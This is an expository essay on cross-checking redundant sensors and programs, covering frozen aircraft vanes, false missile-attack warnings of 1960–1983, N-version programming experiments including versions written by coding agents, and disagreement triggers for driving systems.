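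A better arrangement would identify the frozen vanes and keep the protection running on the good one. That requires evidence from something other than a vane. Other instruments can be used to estimate the angle of attack, because an aircraft's motion and lift both depend on it. Raab and Fezans tested three methods of doing this in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, using recorded flights of an A320 that DLR, the German aerospace centre, uses for research.

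An inertial estimate of the angle of attack compares where the nose points with the direction of travel, using gyroscopes and accelerometers sheltered from ice inside the aircraft. These instruments measure motion relative to the ground, but the angle of attack depends on motion relative to the air, so wind can distort the estimate.

The "synthetic" estimate works backwards from lift. In simplified form, lift is

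L = q·S·(C₀ + C₁·α),

where q is the pressure due to the aircraft's speed through the air, S is the wing area, α is the angle of attack, and C₀ and C₁ are constants measured in flight tests. The accelerometers and the aircraft's weight give L, so a computer can solve for α. Raab and Fezans's full version also allows for Mach number, pitch rate and the positions of the tail surfaces. They fitted it to more than 360 manoeuvres.

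Their remaining method checks how fast the angle of attack changes. A computer can use the laws of motion to calculate from the aircraft's rotation and acceleration how quickly the angle should be rising or falling, then compare the result with the change in the vane's reading. The table shows how far each check differed from the readings of properly working vanes.

| Check | Turn in a 42-knot wind | Slow flight near the stall | Sharp elevator movements |
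|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial angle | About 1.8° too high | Near 0° | Up to about 1° |
| Synthetic angle | Near 0° | Almost 2° too low | Usually 0.3°, with a peak of 1.2° |
| Rate of change | Within 0.15° per second | Within 0.3° per second | Up to about 1° per second |

The turn was ordinary, with 20 degrees of bank. Near the stall, the synthetic estimate went wrong because the model assumes that lift rises linearly with the angle of attack, which is no longer true there. The rate check did well in both cases, but it has a serious gap here because it passes a frozen vane in steady flight, when the angle should not be changing. Raab and Fezans suggest using the synthetic estimate in steady flight and the rate check during manoeuvres.

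The estimate is more useful as a separate reference for checking each vane than as a fourth vote. A fourth vote would not have settled the Lufthansa case, because with two readings at the frozen angle and two at the true one, all four are equally far from the mean. Checking each vane against the estimate would probably not have stopped the first nose-down push either, since that came from a reading only 0.3 degrees over the limit and the estimate can be off by 1 or 2 degrees. But once the true angle had moved several degrees away from the frozen one, the computers could have used the estimate to identify the correct vane.

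The synthetic estimate also shares some weaknesses with the vanes. It needs air pressure readings from probes exposed to the same weather, and Raab and Fezans tuned its constants to match vane measurements. On the Lufthansa flight the airspeed was correct, so the pressure readings were probably sound. Ice that also blocked the probes would corrupt the estimate.

Raab and Fezans used only flights with healthy vanes, because they wanted to see what might cause false alarms. They did not set thresholds. They propose altering recorded flight data to imitate faults such as a blocked vane, which would test whether the checks catch a failure like the Lufthansa one.

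## Missile warning: satellites and radars that must both see an attack

All three vanes on the A321 measured the angle of attack in the same way, so the same conditions could freeze two of them together. The American missile warning network instead compares sensors that rely on different physics, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, while radars on the ground track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud might cause a satellite to register a launch, but it will not cause a radar to detect a missile in the same place.

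On 5 October 1960, before the United States had missile-warning satellites, the warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Borning (1987) explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. The moon reflects radar signals, but a satellite that detects the heat of rocket motors would not have reported a launch.

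Satellites detect an attack before radars do. A missile fired from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites detect the missile's motor within seconds of launch, and processed data are ready within minutes. The radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile up to 15 minutes after launch, about halfway through its flight. Until then, the sensors disagree even in a real attack, because the satellites have detected missiles and the radars have not. A radar's failure to detect missiles is evidence against an attack only once they should have come into its view.

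Requiring both satellites and radars to see an attack resembles a two-of-two trigger, but people apply it by judgement, and there is no published numerical threshold. They check whether both kinds of sensor report similar missiles at the right places and times. Writers on nuclear weapons usually call a report of an attack that is not happening a "false alarm". "False warning" is clearer, because a false alarm from a disagreement trigger would be the opposite mistake, in which the sensors differ and staff dismiss a real attack.

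### The conference ladder

In 1980, senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a series of false warnings. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how four command posts evaluated a possible attack: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland.

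The first step was a missile display conference between duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces could begin moving to survive an attack. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president and had never been convened.

| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
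|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences, including one on 6 June 1980. Four is the better count, because two other records put the 6 June incident below that level. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, does not class it as a threat assessment conference, and NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), records only a missile display conference.

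Routine conferences dealt with harmless events the sensors had picked up, or with changes to the sensors. They averaged about seven a day over the 18 months, rising from four a day in 1979 to twelve in the first half of 1980. Conferences on a possible threat took place about every four days, and none of the 147 involved a real attack. Hart and Goldwater attribute many of the detections to the satellites' sensitivity, which is necessary because a setting that ignored more harmless heat sources might also miss a launch.

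Repeated false alerts gave duty officers plenty of practice, but also taught them to expect every report to be false. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, includes a memo in which State Department adviser Marshall Shulman worried about "complacency" because false alerts were not rare.

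With this many false leads, two reports that arrive close together only weakly confirm an attack. If half of the 147 had come from satellites and half from radars, at random times, a satellite report and a radar report would have fallen within 30 minutes of each other roughly once every three or four years. The cross-check is much stronger than that only because staff also compare the missiles' number, origin and path.

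### Reporting steps in the 2011 instruction

US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role, set out later procedures in a 2011 instruction that newer rules may have replaced. The military released a redacted copy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the instruction's three stages. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer or voice. NORAD's commander assesses any attack on North America. According to the instruction, adjusting the system can change the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them.

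For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. An operator must still take two separate actions to send a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice. One person can do both, so this prevents accidental messages but not mistakes in judgement. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

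The site then opens a voice conference and reports the country of launch and, where the region's rules require it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center checks whether the data are real. If they are false, the site sends a cancellation, and if a fault keeps producing false reports, the site can shut off its own transmissions.

The instruction gives this regional system its top rating for an area only if two infrared sensors cover the entire area from different angles. Two views locate a missile better than one, but both sensors detect heat, so they lack the protection that comes from combining sensors that work on different physical principles.

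### A falling rocket and a real launch

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 4 a.m. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

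Checking radar reports against satellite data, known as dual phenomenology, should reveal when a radar has mistaken an old rocket body for a missile, because the rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Even so, one such radar report led to a threat assessment conference. The warning procedure lets staff take early, reversible steps based on one source, because waiting for confirmation could use up the time they need to protect their forces.

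The March 1980 conference concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces had fired from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible flight paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Even if satellites and radars had both detected this launch correctly, that would not have shown whether it was an attack.

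### False attacks that began after the sensors

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of a strike meant to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. SAC and the Pentagon saw the same picture, so it did not look like a local fault. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

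NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. It could not reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Many accounts, including Borning's, say someone fed a test or training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

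The false warnings of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that a faulty chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and about 100 B-52 crews did, by Borning's count. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. Staff soon doubted the attack because no sensor had detected anything, the displays followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers.

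NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred on 6 June. Budura notes that a smaller incident on 28 May had also involved that configuration, and attributes all three to a bad chip. The evidence doesn't quite prove this. According to the National Security Archive, the defence secretary told President Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

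Accounts also disagree about which false warning woke Brzezinski. The former CIA director Robert Gates recalled that Odom telephoned him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. The archive's 2012 collection applies this passage to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that incident happened at about the right hour and a faulty chip that inserted 2s could have produced 2,200. But the chip would not have produced 250, and Gates also blamed exercise tapes, which were part of the November incident.

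In both incidents, the false attack entered the system downstream of the satellites and radars, so their different physics gave no protection. In November, the screens at several command posts agreed because the same NORAD computers fed them all, which made them a single source. The random fault in June was easier to recognise because it sent different numbers to different places. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, staff would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt.

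The remaining reason was that the satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Other sensors, including the radars that tracked land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had no separate feed from those radars to check NORAD's version against.

After June, NORAD installed a display of the messages it was sending, which it previously couldn't see, and gave line checks a different format from attack warnings. SAC's duty officer used to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions. This added a check for disagreement at the point where the false data had arrived. NORAD also got a separate site for testing software.

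A later GAO review found that false events were still occurring and that NORAD's computers did not process data in the same way as those at the other command posts. The posts could therefore show different numbers during a real attack, and staff might mistake the difference for a computer fault. Hart and Goldwater had similarly doubted whether controllers busy tracing erroneous data in June could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

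### One kind of sensor, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. UPI (2019) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received multiple launch warnings at an early-warning centre near Moscow. He correctly judged them false. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like the heat of rocket motors.

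Radar would have exposed this error, but only after a delay. Borning gives similar flight and detection times for missiles travelling in either direction, so the Soviet radars would have shown nothing for up to 15 minutes, whether or not the attack was real. Petrov had to decide before the radars could help him. People who credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war assume his superiors would have acted without waiting for the radars.

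### Too little time, and sensors that are missing

Submarine-launched missiles leave even less time, because they can be fired from just off the coast. Gates wrote that Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A cross-check that takes ten minutes would finish too late to inform that decision.

Staff also judge a warning partly by how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose the chance of a false threat assessment conference on any day is 4 in 547, the rate over the 18 months that the senators studied, and that a real attack would always lead to a conference. If staff put the chance of an attack that day at one in a million, a conference raises it to about 1 in 7,300. If an international crisis has raised their estimate to one in a thousand, a conference raises it to about 12%. Borning expects officers to be less willing to blame a computer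 during a crisis. That is a reasonable response to the higher risk, but it makes a false warning more dangerous.

Precautions can increase that risk. Soviet forces might have noticed American bombers starting their engines and raised their own readiness, which American forces might have noticed in turn. Pentagon officials saw no such response in June 1980. But after the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

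The cross-check also has geographical gaps. The 2011 instruction that Hayes describes rates a type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. If satellites and radars each cover 75% of the same area, both are rated green, but they may overlap on only half of it. Only one type of sensor could detect a launch from the other half, so the lack of a detection by the other type would not be evidence of a false alarm.

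An enemy might create such a gap deliberately. Hart and Goldwater warn that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based radar network and the command posts. If retaliation required both kinds of sensor, an attacker could block it by destroying the radars. But if one kind were enough whenever the other stopped sending data, an ordinary breakdown could remove the protection against false warnings. Hayes cites breakdowns of this kind in the winter of 2010–11, when two burst water pipes caused significant outages at Strategic Command's headquarters.

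Satellites that detect nuclear explosions provide another kind of evidence, but only after a weapon has gone off. Borning contrasts waiting for such proof with "launch-on-warning", in which a country fires its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Countries face pressure to fire early because an accurate strike could destroy their land-based missiles and other fixed targets. Submarines at sea are much harder to hit, so a country that has them can wait and still retaliate. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system checked for conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. If those conditions held, a few officers in a bunker could start a retaliatory launch.

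### AI in early warning

By 2026, governments had said more about who may decide to use nuclear weapons than about what AI may do before that decision. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step and say that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, though some work continues, such as on cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, is less reassured and calls for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country because adequate safeguards do not yet exist. Warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.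 Human control of the final decision would not by itself make that information reliable. If one model merged the satellite and radar data for every command post, its errors could reach every screen, as the test data did in 1979, unless staff could still see each sensor's data.

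## Programs written independently that failed on the same inputs

Satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake because they work on different physical principles. Copies of a program share the same bugs, so in the 1970s researchers proposed multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run on the same inputs, and a comparator checks their outputs. Three or more versions allow a majority vote, while a pair works as a disagreement trigger.

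By the mid-1980s such pairs were controlling real equipment. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a pair that moved the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings. The system disconnected if the two programs' outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a difference between two programs turned the signals red. Some engineers also wanted to test programs by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and counting every matching output as correct. This avoids having to work out the right answers but misses any error the versions share.

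### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It read up to 100 points from a simulated radar and checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which was the launch decision.

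Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same mistake from all of them.

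The versions then ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed. The average version failed on about 700 inputs, or 0.07%, and the worst on 9,656. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
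|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate to calculate P₀, the probability that no version fails on an input, and P₁, the probability that exactly one does. The probability of a joint failure, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of joint failures at 127 in a million inputs. The observed number, 1,255, is about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

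Programs from both universities had the shared faults, so shared teachers do not explain the result. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed on any of the same inputs.

An average pair of versions would have made a better two-version trigger than versions 8 and 20, with which a comparator might have caught none of version 8's failures. The table implies that a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.36 if failures were independent. When one version was wrong, the other was also wrong about 2% of the time, so a comparator would have caught at least 98% of failures, even though joint failures were 36 times as common as independence predicts.

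### The mistakes that coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one version. The faults unique to one version included ordinary slips. One programmer wrote y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures.

The shared faults were harder to spot. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of the two. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on every input where the second did.

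Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. An earlier experiment had used the same specification, so they had a chance to remove its ambiguities. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the faults left in a well-tested program are disproportionately ones it shares with its partner.

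### Students, tests and what counts as failure

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent multi-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the experiment a class project that used casual programming methods, a specification too short to allow much diversity, and too few acceptance tests. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

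Knight and Leveson answered that all the university experiments, including their critics', had used students. They accepted that professionals might produce different results, but said they would not necessarily produce fewer joint failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student with no such experience. The 200 tests were only an entry check on programs that the programmers had already tested. The million inputs simulated use in service, following what people at Boeing considered realistic. The short specification left out the algorithms on purpose. A rival experiment at UCLA used a 64-page specification that included them, which left its programmers less room to differ.

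The critics also said they had got different results. In the UCLA experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. But a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether its programs failed independently. A better comparison is a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. The team that analysed it, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence.

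Mark Joseph objected that a multi-version system gives a wrong answer only if its versions are wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Their reply holds for a system that must keep running, but a trigger is supposed to stop when its channels differ, so the objection matters more for a trigger than for a voter. For a trigger, the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the number of times versions agreed on a wrong answer. The real number is probably close to that limit, because Knight and Leveson got the same failures when they repeated the vote on each of the 241 results separately, and a majority can get a yes-or-no result wrong only if its versions give the same wrong answer.

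Some of the dispute concerned claims that Knight and Leveson say they never made. They did not conclude that multi-version programming is useless. Three-version votes failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version, though they would have failed on about one if the versions had failed independently. In one text of their paper, Knight and Leveson advise against using the method in crucial systems until more evidence is available. The published wording limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

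### Why hard inputs make independent programs fail together

Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already presented a model in which programs fail on the same inputs even when their programmers have no contact.

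Let θ(x), theta, be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. A difficult input has a high θ. If two programmers work separately, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. When some inputs are harder than others, as is almost always the case, independently written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

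Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has probability θ = 0.5 of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single program fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 0.25 = 0.25% of inputs, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. A comparator would miss up to half of each program's failures.

A majority vote among three such programs is no more reliable than a single program. On a hard input, at least two of the three are wrong half the time, so the vote also fails on 0.5% of inputs. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, the vote would do worse, failing on 0.65% of inputs compared with 0.6% for a single program. Requiring five programs to agree would help, but all five would still fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If their failures were independent, they would all fail on only about three inputs in a trillion.

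These figures are averages over programs drawn at random. A particular pair may do much better or worse, as versions 8 and 20 did.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

The Eckhardt–Lee model draws every program from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written with deliberately different methods, and showed that this can reduce joint failures. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the same averaging gives

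P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, again with θ = 0.5. If the same inputs are hard for both, the joint failure rate is 0.25%, as before. If they have no hard inputs in common, it is zero. For the pair to do as well as it would if failures were independent, at most one in every 100 of A's hard inputs can also be hard for B. The pair's advantage over two programs written by the same method also shrinks as the overlap grows, and disappears when the overlap is complete.

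A mixed pair also does at least as well as the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because θ_A·θ_B is never more than half of θ_A² + θ_B². It does not always beat the better of those two pairs. If method B is worse on every input, two programs by method A are the better choice.

Doubts like Bloomfield and Rushby's about quantifying the benefit of diversity have a long history in software. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found no agreement on the size of the benefit. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli rejected experiments as a basis for assuming that the most critical programs fail independently.

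### Versions written by language models

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently.

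Nearly all of these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side. The condition is either true or false, so two versions with this mistake give the same wrong answer and a comparator detects no difference. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal and with several companies' models. A rarer shared failure again involved rounding angles, but here Ron and colleagues blame an ambiguity in the specification.

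The agents produced 3.7 times as many joint failures as would be expected if their programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. This ratio doesn't show whose errors were more correlated, because it counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or 18 do. The published totals fit exactly if 18 versions shared 419 failing inputs and two others shared ten more. In that case, when one version in a random pair failed, the other would also have failed about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the students.

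Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method. Across all possible groups of three versions, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But 56% of single versions never failed, which means much of the benefit is protection against choosing a bad version.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found smaller gains on a broader set of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. After the researchers removed programs that failed basic tests, single programs passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for votes of three programs and 91% for votes of five. Votes of three achieved 43% of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, and votes of five achieved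 44%. When all the programs came from one model, votes achieved about a quarter of the expected improvement. Changing the prompt made little difference.

That comparison treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so it counts the Eckhardt–Lee effect as correlation. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by separately analysing edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Failures overlapped significantly in 66% of program pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

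No combination of models beat the best single one, GPT-OSS, which passed every test 98% of the time. The study left out the largest frontier models, so newer systems may do better, alone or together. It also measured only voting. Adding a weaker model can help a comparator even when it would make a vote less accurate, as long as the two models fail on different inputs. In one contest problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns even though most had the same misconception. Comparing two of them would have exposed an error on any input where only one was wrong.

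## Assisted and driverless cars: cameras, lidar and driving models that disagree

Comparing two driving systems can also help catch their mistakes. In *Arguing Machines*, the MIT researchers Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019) ran a second steering system alongside Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, in a car on the road, and alerted the driver when the two systems' steering decisions differed. Part of the funding came from the settlement of a class action against Toyota over the sudden-acceleration complaints that NASA had investigated.

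Autopilot was then in its first generation and used vision software from the supplier Mobileye. The second system was a neural network that turned video of the road directly into a steering angle. The comparison used only the two systems' steering angles, so it could be made without knowing how Autopilot worked.

### A gap of three degrees for one second

Before comparing the two angles, the software caps each at 10 degrees to either side and divides it by 10, so each output lies between −1 and 1. The disagreement index is the difference between the outputs, added up over 30 video frames, or one second. The threshold is 10, which a steady gap of about 3.3 degrees would reach. Capping the angles hides some disagreements. If one system's angle is 12 degrees and the other's is 30, both count as 10 and the index stays at zero.

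The data came from 16 Teslas that drove for 420 hours on Autopilot, with 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. Fridman and colleagues trained the second network to reproduce Autopilot's steering on stretches where Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, although they call the network independently trained. If Autopilot regularly made a certain mistake, the network would have learned it as the right answer.

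In the best-known result, the index correctly sorted 90.4% of one-second windows into ordinary driving or the period around a disengagement, which ran from five seconds before to one second after. Fridman and colleagues sampled the windows evenly from the two groups and treated every disengagement as a sign of a difficult scene. The paper's opening pages make a stronger claim than this method supports, that the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators considered tricky. In the last second of each period the driver may already have been steering, so some of the measured disagreement may be between the network and the driver.

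On a real journey, windows around disengagements are much rarer than windows of ordinary driving. Six seconds for each of 6,500 disengagements adds up to about 11 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. If the trigger misclassified 9.6% of each kind, it would flag about 35,000 seconds around disengagements and 141,000 seconds of ordinary driving. Four in five flagged seconds would be false alarms, which would take up more than five minutes of every hour. The false alarms would probably come in runs, so the driver would see fewer separate warnings than these totals suggest, but still too many to take each one seriously.

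In the test car, a screen showed a warning less than 200 milliseconds after the camera recorded the scene, but nothing blocked Autopilot's steering. Fridman and colleagues say the system appeared to work reliably during a demonstration in the evening rush hour, which is weak evidence for judging a safety device.

### What a human referee costs

The same paper tests the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where errors are easier to count. The primary network, ResNet-50, made five guesses for each of 50,000 images, and all five were wrong for 8.0% of them. Whenever its first guess differed from that of a second network, VGG-16, the image went to a human, who Fridman and colleagues assumed was always right. This reduced the error to 2.8%. Combining the two networks' predictions without a human reduced it only to 7.8%.

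The human would have had to check 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the total. For 78% of those, ResNet's five guesses already included the right answer. Correcting one error would have taken about 4.5 checks, compared with 12.5 if the human had checked images at random.

The two networks often made the same error. ResNet's first guess was wrong on 25.2% of the images, and the comparison with VGG caught 57.6% of those errors. On the rest, VGG gave the same wrong label out of 1,000 possible ones. When the two networks agreed, they were wrong about 14% of the time. Some of those images may have debatable labels, but a likely common cause is that both networks learned from the same training set.

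The study is now dated. Tesla has long since replaced the Mobileye system, and some cars carry passengers with no driver to decide between systems that disagree. Steering angles are also a poor basis for comparison in town, where two systems can choose different but safe plans. If a van blocks the lane, for example, one may plan to pass it and the other to wait behind it. Much of the later research instead compares what the systems perceive.

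### Matching objects that never match exactly

Two object detectors never draw exactly the same box around a pedestrian, so a comparison needs a rule for when two detections count as the same. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use a common one. The detections must have the same class, such as "person", and their boxes must overlap enough. The measure of overlap is

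IoU = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by either box,

where IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Nagao and Machida set the threshold at 0.5. Two boxes of the same size reach exactly 0.5 when one sits a third of a box's width to the side of the other. For a car seen from behind, that is about 60 centimetres, but for a pedestrian it is less than 20. The rule is therefore strictest about position for the narrowest objects. It also ignores distance, so two detectors can match in the image while disagreeing about how far away the pedestrian is.

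Nagao and Machida tested their detectors on 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. They calculated the average share of objects that every detector got wrong and the share that every detector got right, counting false detections as objects. A comparison would find a difference on the rest.

| Set-up | All wrong together | Outputs differ | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 19.4% | – | 80.6% |
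| One model, two cameras | 15.5% | 7.8% | 76.7% |
| One model, five cameras | 9.7% | 21.6% | 68.7% |
| Two models, one camera | 9.6% | 17.9% | 72.5% |
| Five models, one camera | 4.4% | 32.8% | 62.8% |

Adding a second model removed about as many errors on which the outputs agreed as adding four more cameras. The extra cameras sat up to 60 centimetres off centre, so some of the differences they produced came from the shifted view. The two models still shared many mistakes. If their errors had been independent, their individual error rates imply that both would have been wrong on at most 3.4% of objects.

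The choice of models also determines how often a disagreement check is triggered. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects and differed on 8.7%. FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, were both wrong on only 7.1% but differed on 25.1%. A car that stopped for every disagreement would hardly move if its models differed on a quarter of all objects. A usable trigger has to ignore objects outside the car's path and wait for a difference to persist. These were small models tested on simulated images, so a commercial car should do better on both measures.

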